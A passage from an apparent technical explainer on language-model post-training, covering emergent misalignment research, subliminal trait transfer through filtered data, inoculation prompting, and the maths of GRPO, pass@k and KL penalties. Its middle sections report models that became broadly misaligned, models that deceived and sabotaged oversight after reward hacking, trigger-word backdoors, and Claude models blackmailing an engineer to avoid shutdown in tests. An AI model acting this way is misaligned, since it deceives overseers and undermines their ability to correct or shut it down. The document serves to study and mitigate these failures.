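With $c = 3$, the model should answer when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. With $c = 0$, a guess never scores lower than admitting ignorance, so RL that only rewards correct answers encourages guessing. SFT can teach something similar if the developer probes the model first, as Gekhman and colleagues did, and writes "I don't know" only for the questions the model can't answer. RL makes the probing unnecessary, because the model's own rollouts show what it gets right. Neither Gekhman and colleagues nor Kutasov and colleagues ran RL on the same facts, so their experiments support Schulman's account of the problem with SFT more than the proposed solution.

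### Narrow data with broad effects

Demonstrations can also change behaviour far outside their subject. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this effect in February 2025, named it *emergent misalignment*, and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security vulnerability and no comment pointing it out. As one would expect, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks.

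The researchers then asked the model eight questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o rated how harmful each answer was, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. In some of these, the model asserted that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, or gave plainly illegal advice. The misalignment rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and almost zero for weaker models.

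The most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for a vulnerability, for example to teach a class. Training on this data didn't cause the broad misalignment, so the code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference is the assistant's apparent intent, which looks malicious when it slips a security hole into a user's program but helpful when it supplies an example for a class.

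They also compared the insecure-code model with one they had trained to comply with harmful requests. That model complied but didn't become broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests but gave malicious answers to harmless ones. So the effect isn't simply a loss of safety training. It also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a base model that had never had safety training.

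Fine-tuning on other kinds of bad data can cause as much misalignment as insecure code, or more. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write bad advice in response to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of these datasets made it more misaligned than fine-tuning it on insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, although obviously wrong advice also led to more absurd answers, which were counted as incoherent. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%.

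Almost all of this data is synthetic. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on incorrect answers written by humans, broad misalignment appeared only if the trained model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Ordinary mistakes in human-written demonstrations may therefore be less dangerous than the reported rates of misalignment suggest.

### The same effect from a reward

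In these SFT experiments, the bad demonstrations came from a model instructed to be wrong, so the student might have copied a malicious tone in the text. Wang and colleagues tested this possibility with RL, where there is no outside text to copy. They trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini in four fields with a grader that rewarded inaccurate replies. For comparison, they also used a grader that rewarded accurate ones.

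The models rewarded for inaccurate replies became broadly misaligned in many of these fields, and more so as training went on. The training rewarded only inaccuracy, so the rest of the behaviour must have come largely from the model. Some chains of thought referred to a character other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT".

The starting model mattered more under RL than under SFT. Wang and colleagues repeated both kinds of training on "helpful-only" versions of the models, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. These versions became about as misaligned as the ordinary ones after SFT, but substantially more misaligned after RL. They suggest that on-policy training depends more on what the model already does, and a helpful-only model already writes more harmful replies for a reward to strengthen. But the SFT experiments used GPT-4o and the RL experiments used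 o3-mini, so the difference could also come from the models.

A reward that a model can earn by cheating is a more realistic risk than a reward for giving bad advice. Wang and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they deceived and sabotaged oversight more often. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this kind of spread as a local shortcut turning into a general habit of pursuing whatever the model can get an evaluator to reward.

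The similarity between the SFT and RL results led researchers to look for a shared cause inside the models. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after training using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity made that model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better.

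On this account, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and a narrow dataset changes which character it imitates when it answers as the assistant. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points to converging evidence that the internal activity of separately trained misaligned models changes in nearly the same direction. The account explains why a reward for wrong car advice can be enough, since pretraining has already taught the model what a malicious character writes.

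### Traits that pass through a filter

Developers cannot always prevent such effects by reading the demonstrations and deleting anything suspicious. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only replies made up of numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on them. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Lists from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. The researchers call this transfer of a trait *subliminal learning*.

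Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, used it as the teacher, and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from its lists. A student trained on what remained gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times the rate for students of well-behaved teachers.

In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote reasoning for school mathematics problems, and the researchers discarded every solution that was wrong or showed any sign of misalignment. The student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls. Developers often have a model attempt many problems and then fine-tune a model on the correct attempts. The result matters for this practice because checking the answers doesn't remove the other traits of the model that wrote them.

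The numbers don't seem to contain a coded message that any model could learn. Putting the same lists in a model's prompt, instead of training on them, had no effect. Transmission also failed between most pairs of different models. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same parameters.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why a shared starting point matters. Its core fits in a few lines if we assume that the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let both models start at the same parameters, and let the teacher take a small step $\Delta_T$ that lowers some loss $\mathcal{L}_T$, such as the loss on statements about owls. On any input $x$, the teacher's outputs change by about $J(x)\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J(x)$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. One imitation step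 then moves the student by

$$\Delta_S \propto \sum_x J(x)^\top J(x)\,\Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S \propto \sum_x \lVert J(x)\,\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The sum can't be negative, whatever the inputs are. Unless it is zero, the student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction and lowers $\mathcal{L}_T$, even if every $x$ is a list of numbers. A student with different starting parameters has a different $J$, so the result no longer follows. The theorem covers one small step and doesn't predict the size of the effect. In the experiments the size varied, and with open-weight Qwen and Gemma models, preferences for some animals didn't transfer at all.

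### How developers use these effects

The classroom control suggests a way to limit what a model learns from flawed training data. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer tells the model in the training prompts to show the unwanted trait, for example with "write code with security holes", and leaves this instruction out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) found that the method can reduce how often the trait appears after training.

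The SFT update suggests a reason. If a token that begins a security hole normally has a probability of 0.05, its logit gets a push of 0.95. If the added instruction raises the probability to 0.80, the push falls to 0.20, and the model needs to change much less to fit the same demonstration. Part of what it does learn is also tied to the instruction.

That tie can be a weakness, because a model that has learned to misbehave on instruction might do so again when a user's prompt resembles the instruction. The pseudonymous blogger bigsnarfdude, who reports replicating April 2026 work by Dubiński and colleagues, describes inoculation as suppressing misalignment only on the surface. The evidence is thin, but Betley and colleagues had already shown that a model can learn misalignment that appears only when a particular trigger word is present.

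Kutasov and colleagues studied the opposite problem, how to make good behaviour spread. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on replies in which the assistant did nothing wrong, but this barely helped. They then instructed the model to consider its ethical position when writing the replies, and removed the instruction before training. The new replies contained the same decisions but more reasoning about values.

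| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No added data | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, good behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

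The last dataset is the least like the test, because a person has the dilemma and the AI only talks, whereas in the test the AI has tools and faces the dilemma itself. Yet training on 3 million tokens of advice did as well as training on 85 million tokens of imitation tests. The advice-trained model also did best overall on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not held-out measures from such audits, so it mostly made the test less useful for detecting problems.

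One of the ablations suggests that training transferred mostly because of the quality of the replies, rather than the unfamiliarity of the scenarios. In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each reply with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without that step, the misaligned rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added data, even though the scenarios were just as remote from the test.

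Training on documents can improve a model's behavior even when the documents don't demonstrate any replies. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on texts about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then on ordinary chat data. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about AI characters, many of them from science fiction. Supporting this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the test scenario had a name other than Claude. Model Spec Midtraining, another Anthropic project from May 2026 listed on the company's *Alignment Science Blog*, similarly teaches a model the content of its written specification before alignment training begins.

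Most of these experiments used SFT because it is quicker to iterate with, but Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in RL with suitable rewards. Adding tool descriptions to simple RL chat tasks also made the model improve faster on the blackmail tests, even though it never needed the tools. The gain was small but significant.

Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports on a similar approach, training a model on documents about AI before the final stages of training. Documents about misaligned AIs made the model less aligned on closely related tests, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On more realistic chat and agent tests, documents about aligned and misaligned AIs led to about the same scores. The benefits lasted through RL in the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues,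 but their RL tasks also rewarded harmless behaviour, which made them an easier test of persistence than training aimed at reasoning.

Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, published *Interpretability team priorities update* seven months after the same company's *Teaching Claude Why*. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because several of the datasets that Kutasov and colleagues tried also transferred badly, and they had to search for the ones that worked.

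AI may be good at searching for training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for methods to reduce ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat methods from 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, public benchmarks already measured these problems, and this kind of search needs a score to improve.

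### What keeps a lesson narrow

Nobody can yet reliably predict how far a dataset's effects will spread, but several factors clearly matter, including the share of harmful examples. Betley and colleagues cite a result by Wang and colleagues that broad misalignment emerged only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. About 200 harmless examples were enough to fully suppress the misalignment from insecure code, at least on the tests used.

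Whether a lesson shows up outside its training task also depends on how closely the prompt resembles the training format. Betley and colleagues trained a model on number lists generated by a model instructed to be evil, and the trained model was most misaligned when the test questions were formatted like the lists. The insecure-code model also gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer inside a Python template. A developer who tests only in ordinary chat could therefore wrongly conclude that a lesson has not spread, when it appears only in prompts that resemble the training data.

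Stopping training early is less promising here than it was for unknown facts. Betley and colleagues checked a Qwen model every ten steps. Its coding behaviour began to change before step 40, and its broader misalignment became distinguishable at about step 40. Both then kept increasing, so there was no point at which the model had learned the task but avoided the broader misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no strong runs that fitted the narrow data equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere.

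One explanation is that the broad lesson is easier to learn. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites work by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that describes broad misalignment as an easily reached solution. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a popular summary of the research, reports that the broad solution had a lower loss than a narrow one and was more robust to disturbance. If so, teaching only the narrow lesson requires data that the broad one fits less well, such as harmless examples or requests that give a reason for the bad code.

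Zhang and colleagues used the original model's internal activity while it read each test question to predict how aligned the answers to that question would be after narrow training. They also found that training shifted the model's activity in similar ways on the training prompts and the test questions. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature sometimes became more active during training before the model's sampled answers showed any misalignment, so this increase can serve as a warning sign.

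## How one reward number changes a whole reply

One step of RL with GRPO goes like this:

1. The training software picks a prompt and samples a group of $G$ rollouts.
2. A program, a person or a reward model gives each rollout a reward $r_i$.
3. The software converts each reward into an *advantage* by comparing it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

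4. For every token in the rollout, the software finds the change in the parameters that would make that token more likely, and multiplies it by $A_i$. It then adds up the results and takes a small step in that direction:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

This is a *policy gradient*. (Many versions also divide by the length of the reply.) The gradient on the right is the one SFT uses. SFT gives every token of a demonstration a weight of +1, while RL gives every token of a rollout the same weight $A_i$, which can be negative.

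Subtracting the mean reward makes individual updates much less noisy. Lambert notes that this noise is a particular problem when most rewards are zero. The subtraction hardly affects the direction of the average update. Pushing up every possible reply equally would change nothing, since the probabilities have to add up to one.

### A group of eight

Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

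| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore gets a large weight, partly because of the division by the standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the rollouts get the same reward. A lone correct rollout then gets a weight of only +0.875. Lambert points out that this reduces the weight on a prompt that the model solves once in eight attempts, which may be the one it could learn most from.

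### Which tokens earned the reward

Now suppose the group consists of two copies of reply A ("The answer is 42."), five of D ("The answer is 48.") and one of E ("I like trains."). Every token in A gets +1.73, including "The", which also opens all five copies of D.

The tokens start to receive different updates when the software adds up the rollouts. "42" appears only in correct replies, and the average push on its logit is +0.42. "The" gets a positive weight twice and a negative weight five times, but its logit also rises when the software pushes down the "I" in E, and its average push is +0.07.

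That small push is in the wrong direction. The toy model is right 25% of the time after "The" but 32% overall, because replies that open with "42" or "答案" are always right. With enough rollouts, the average push on "The" would be slightly negative. This group happened to include neither of those openings, so it provided no evidence for them.

To estimate how many rollouts it takes to get the direction right, we can hold the model's probabilities fixed and require the average push to be at least two standard errors away from zero. By this standard, the choice between "42" and "48" needs about 6 rollouts, and the choice of "The" needs about 56. The number scales with the inverse square of the effect, so a choice that changes the success rate by one percentage point needs roughly 100 times as many rollouts as one that changes it by ten.

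Some choices, such as a coin flip between two synonyms, have no effect on the reward. They get random pushes that partly cancel. Over $n$ rollouts, the total push on a useful token grows in proportion to $n$, while the total on a token that doesn't affect the reward typically grows with $\sqrt{n}$. In the toy example, using the plain reward minus its average, the totals after 8 rollouts are about 1.2 for "42" and 0.7 for the coin flip. After 800 rollouts, they are about 120 and 7. Learning from a single score is slow because a long chain of thought contains thousands of choices, most of which have little or no effect on the reward.

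An older algorithm, PPO, tries to shorten the process with a *value network*, a second model that predicts the final reward from each partial text. A perfect value network for the toy prompt would predict 0.32 before the reply starts, 0.25 after "The" and 1 after "The answer is 42". The changes give the credit for each token: −0.07 for "The", nothing for "answer" and "is", and +0.75 for "42". They add up to 0.68, which is A's reward minus the average. GRPO does without this network, which saves the memory for another copy of the model. Lambert adds that researchers haven't settled how best to train a value network from a language model. (On-policy distillation gets its finer signal from a teacher model instead.)

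### How much information a score carries

The model wrote all the text in a rollout, so the reward is the only information that comes from outside. For a pass-or-fail reward and a success rate of $p$, the average amount is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* is therefore right that a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per reply, but the reward carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. The amount falls from 0.90 bits in the toy model to 0.47 at a success rate of 10% and 0.08 at 1%, where the result is almost always the expected failure. A finer grade can carry more, up to 3.3 bits on a ten-point scale.

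A demonstration carries $-\log_2 \pi(y \mid x)$ bits of information, which measures how surprising the text is to the model. This is 2.3 bits for reply A and 5.6 for reply C, so the two methods provide fairly similar amounts of information for very short replies. Longer replies widen the gap. In the mathematics data that Li and colleagues used, the model gave the training text an average probability of about 0.8 per token. At that rate, a 1,000-token solution carries at least 320 bits. RL would need at least 320 rollouts to get as much information from its rewards, and about 4,000 if the model succeeds 1% of the time.

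These bit counts explain why RL needs so many rollouts, but they don't mean that a model learns hundreds of times more mathematics from a demonstration than from a rollout. Most of the bits in a demonstration describe one writer's choice of words, while every bit of a reward is about whether the answer was right.

### When every rollout fails

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. At a success rate of 1%, all eight fail 0.99⁸ ≈ 92% of the time.

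| Success rate on the prompt | Chance that all 8 rollouts fail | Chance that all 512 fail |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 5% | about 0% |
| 10% | 43% | about 0% |
| 1% | 92% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 60% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 95% |

Groups of replies that are all correct are as useless for training as groups that are all wrong. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards both kinds and samples again until the batch is full. This keeps every batch informative, but in one comparison it took three to six times as many samples. The model still can't learn from a problem if none of its sampled replies are correct.

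Even when a rare success turns up, *clipping* can limit what the model learns from it. Developers often take several gradient steps on the same batch of rollouts, and PPO and GRPO use clipping to keep those steps from changing the model too much. Once a token with a positive advantage has become more likely by some factor, often 1.2, the software stops pushing its probability up until the next batch. "42" can go from 0.25 to 0.30 within a batch, but "答案" can only go from 0.02 to 0.024. Lambert warns that this can stop a model from learning rare but important reasoning steps. Some newer algorithms raise the upper limit, or cap the size of each token's push instead of removing it.

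When every rollout on a prompt fails, training on easier prompts can also make a rare correct reply even rarer, because no successful rollout pushes its probability back up. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces lost abilities to such prompts, which the base model occasionally answers correctly, but too rarely for a correct reply to appear reliably in a group of rollouts. In its study of 3,000 prompts, models trained with ordinary GRPO lost the ability to solve problems of this kind. A modified method preserved that ability by training towards the reward only on prompts where the base model had produced enough correct replies, and keeping the model near its starting probabilities on the rest.

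### Whether RL adds abilities or sharpens them

If RL can only strengthen what it samples, it may do no more than make a model's occasional successes reliable. Researchers call this *sharpening*. They test for it with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a single problem with success rate $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 1% and its pass@256 is 92%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k at a large $k$ shows which problems the model can solve at all.

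In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small $k$, but their starting models overtook them as $k$ grew. In one experiment, the researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems with GRPO and tested it on those problems and on 821 others.

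| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions because pass@1 rewards reliability. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 7.5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training changes the model so that it always solves the first problem and never solves the second, both scores become 50%, and the original model does better when each is given ten or more attempts.

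The two models solved mostly the same problems. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the RL-trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved. The base model also assigned high probability to replies written by the trained model, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

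A model with hundreds of attempts could hit some answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues checked the hardest problems that each model solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They read every chain of thought that led to a right answer. The base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The curves also crossed in coding, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because a program has to pass a set of tests.

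Six RL algorithms ended up with similar scores, so the result was not specific to GRPO. Sampling more randomly from the trained model, to match the variety of the base model's output, closed only part of the gap. Adding a small KL penalty gave a similar pass@1 but a much lower pass@128, so it did not protect the base model's range.

The main opposing argument comes from ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project that ran RL for thousands of steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its developers argued that sharpening is typical in fields where the starting model is already well trained, but that prolonged RL can substantially extend a model's reasoning in other fields.

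Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), a team that included several of ProRL's developers, tested this in *The Invisible Leash*. They gave the models between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question and recorded which questions each one ever solved. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never did, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the starting model could solve. Chance alone would produce some gains and some losses, but not almost four losses for every gain.

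Results varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both it and the starting model reached 100% within 2,048 attempts, a clear case of sharpening. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL raised first-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%, but after 1,024 attempts the starting model led by 40% to 30%. On three other tasks, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. RL therefore did extend what the model could solve on some tasks, as ProRL's developers had argued, but the losses elsewhere were larger. The starting model was also not strictly a base model, since its developers had already fine-tuned it on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.

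Some of the limit comes from how little the model explores. ProRL used 16 rollouts per prompt and stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, continued from that point with 512 rollouts per prompt, and the model's mathematics scores began to rise again. They explain this by analysing a single update. Pushing up the correct replies in a group and pushing down the wrong ones both raise the total probability of being correct, but correct replies missing from the group can lose probability to the ones that the software pushes up. A reply with a probability of 0.02 is missing from 85% of groups of eight, but from only 0.003% of groups of 512. In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens, small groups made some of them less likely, while very large groups made all of them more likely.

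Liu and colleagues conclude that some apparent limits of RLVR come from the design of the algorithm. This fits the table of all-failed groups above, but the table also shows that adding rollouts has limits. At a success rate of 0.01%, all 512 rollouts in a group nearly always fail. Rising scores also don't show that the model can solve problems previously out of reach, since sharpening raises scores too. When Yue and colleagues increased the group size from 8 to 32, pass@128 improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

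Later work has tried to show that a loss of range is unavoidable. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) treats a model as a mixture of solution strategies that it uses across many problems. RL multiplies each strategy's weight by a factor that grows with the strategy's average success rate. Suppose a model uses algebra half the time and diagrams half the time, and that nine problems in ten can be solved only with algebra and the tenth only with diagrams. If RL raises algebra's share to 99%, pass@1 rises from 50% to 89%, but pass@8 falls from 99.6% to 91%. Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve at least one problem, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem.

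The conclusion depends on that condition, because if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, shifting weight to it doesn't lower performance on any of them. Even when performance does drop on some problems, the starting model is guaranteed to overtake the trained one at large $k$ only if the drop affects the problems the starting model was least likely to solve. The theorem also assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't show whether RL could create a new one.

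The answer to that last question depends partly on what counts as new. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 20% of the time. It completes the solution about once in ten million attempts. If RL on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model completes the solution 35% of the time. For anyone using the model, this is a new ability, because no realistic number of attempts would have produced the whole solution before training. It would also show up as a gain in pass@256. One could still call it sharpening, since the base model could already do each step some of the time. The losses in these experiments are good evidence that common RL recipes narrow a model's range, but they don't prove that RL can never extend it. The experiments also used fairly small open models, mostly on problems that the model answers in one go, and Yue and colleagues suggest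 that larger-scale training or repeated interaction with an environment could lead to different results.

### Supplying what sampling doesn't find

SFT can push hard on replies that the model would rarely sample. In the toy model, its push on reply C is 0.98. RL's push on C is the reply's probability times its advantage, 0.02 × 0.68 ≈ 0.014, when averaged over many groups and not divided by the standard deviation.

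This difference appears in pass@k. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek fine-tuned on long reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1. Unlike the RL-trained version, the fine-tuned version stayed clearly ahead of the base model at every number of attempts. The stronger teacher and the different training data could each explain part of this.

Wu and colleagues ran a closer comparison, using SFT and DAPO on the same base model and the same set of mathematics problems. With 256 attempts per question, SFT matched or extended the base model's range on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the scores crossed:

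| Model | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 63.2% |
| After SFT | 36.0% | 66.9% |
| After RL with DAPO | 40.8% | 55.2% |

RL gave the better first answer, which is what matters for most uses. But a developer who can check answers automatically and generate many attempts might prefer the SFT model here, because it gave a wider range of answers.

A few demonstrations can bring hard problems within RL's reach. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem. They chose 10 problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it never solved, and fine-tuned it on a teacher model's solutions to these 20. They then ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the whole process three times. Across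 five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR. Of 538 test problems that the starting models had never solved, the trained models solved 226. They no longer solved about 38 problems that the starting models could solve, so the method reduced narrowing but did not eliminate it.

The demonstrations may not explain all of this, because the method also changed which problems RL trained on. Some of the starting scores also look suspiciously low. One of the five models, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on the first attempt. It may have run out of space before finishing its answers, in which case the teacher's solutions could have helped by teaching it to finish sooner. The method also didn't always beat ordinary RLVR, which gave Qwen3-8B a higher pass@256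 on two of the three benchmarks.

Jiang and colleagues describe several ways to mix demonstrations into RL. ReLIFT alternates RL with SFT on the hardest questions. Another method switches to demonstrations whenever the model's rollouts score badly. BREAD starts some rollouts partway through an expert's solution, so the model only has to find the rest. If a solution needs two ideas and the model has a 1% chance of finding each, eight rollouts from the beginning have a 0.08% chance of including a complete solution. If the expert's text supplies the first idea, that chance rises to 7.7%, so RL more often has a correct solution to reinforce. Once the model finds the second idea reliably, the developer can shorten the expert's part and let the model practise finding the first.

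## What decides between replies that earn the same reward

A reward does not rank replies that earn the same score. In the toy example, replies A ("The answer is 42."), B ("42") and C ("答案 is 42.") all earn 1, so any mix of them gets the maximum reward. Which mix training produces depends on the starting model, the training algorithm and chance.

### With a KL penalty, tied replies keep their odds

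The simplest case is training with a KL penalty until the model can't improve any further. Write $\pi_0$ for the starting model, which here is also the reference model. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the tilted target introduced earlier by rewriting this as a single KL divergence. Both sums weight each reply by $\pi(y)$, so they combine into one:

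$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The terms $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ add up to some number $Z$ instead of 1. Dividing each of them by $Z$ gives a proper distribution, $\pi_\star$, and

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\star), \qquad \pi_\star(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions match. The best possible policy is therefore $\pi_\star$ itself. For any two replies, it gives

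$$\frac{\pi_\star(A)}{\pi_\star(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\; e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the odds stay where they started.

| Reply | Reward | Start | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum as β approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The answer is 42. | 1 | 0.200 | 0.485 | 0.625 |
| B: 42 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.243 | 0.3125 |
| C: 答案 is 42. | 1 | 0.020 | 0.049 | 0.0625 |
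| D: The answer is 48. | 0 | 0.600 | 0.197 | 0 |
| E: I like trains. | 0 | 0.080 | 0.026 | 0 |

A is twice as likely as B and ten times as likely as C in every column. The last column is what one would get by sampling from the starting model and discarding every wrong answer. It is also the always-correct policy closest to the starting model in reverse KL, which matters for forgetting. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence, so evidence that fits A and B equally well doesn't change their relative odds.

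The formula describes the end point of training, but a real run may stop far from it. Yue and colleagues found that adding a small KL penalty still left pass@128 much lower, which wouldn't happen if the model had reached an optimum like the one in the table. Many developers now leave the penalty out. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists GLM-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3 among the recipes without one. TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, sets $\beta$ to zero because its developers found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

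### Without the penalty, the likelier reply pulls ahead

When $\beta$ is zero, the final split between A, B and C depends on the route that training takes. Averaged over many rollouts, a plain policy-gradient step changes each reply's logit in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the expected reward, 0.32 at the start. The pushes are +0.136 for A, +0.068 for B, +0.014 for C, −0.192 for D and −0.026 for E.

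A, B and C have the same advantage, 0.68, but the push on A's logit is twice the push on B's and ten times the push on C's because the model writes A that much more often. The odds between the replies depend only on the differences between their logits, so these unequal pushes move the odds towards A at each step. The difference between the pushes grows as A's lead grows. The table below shows the results in the toy model, with very small steps and no sampling noise.

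| Correct replies, as a share of all replies | A | B | C | A's share of the correct replies |
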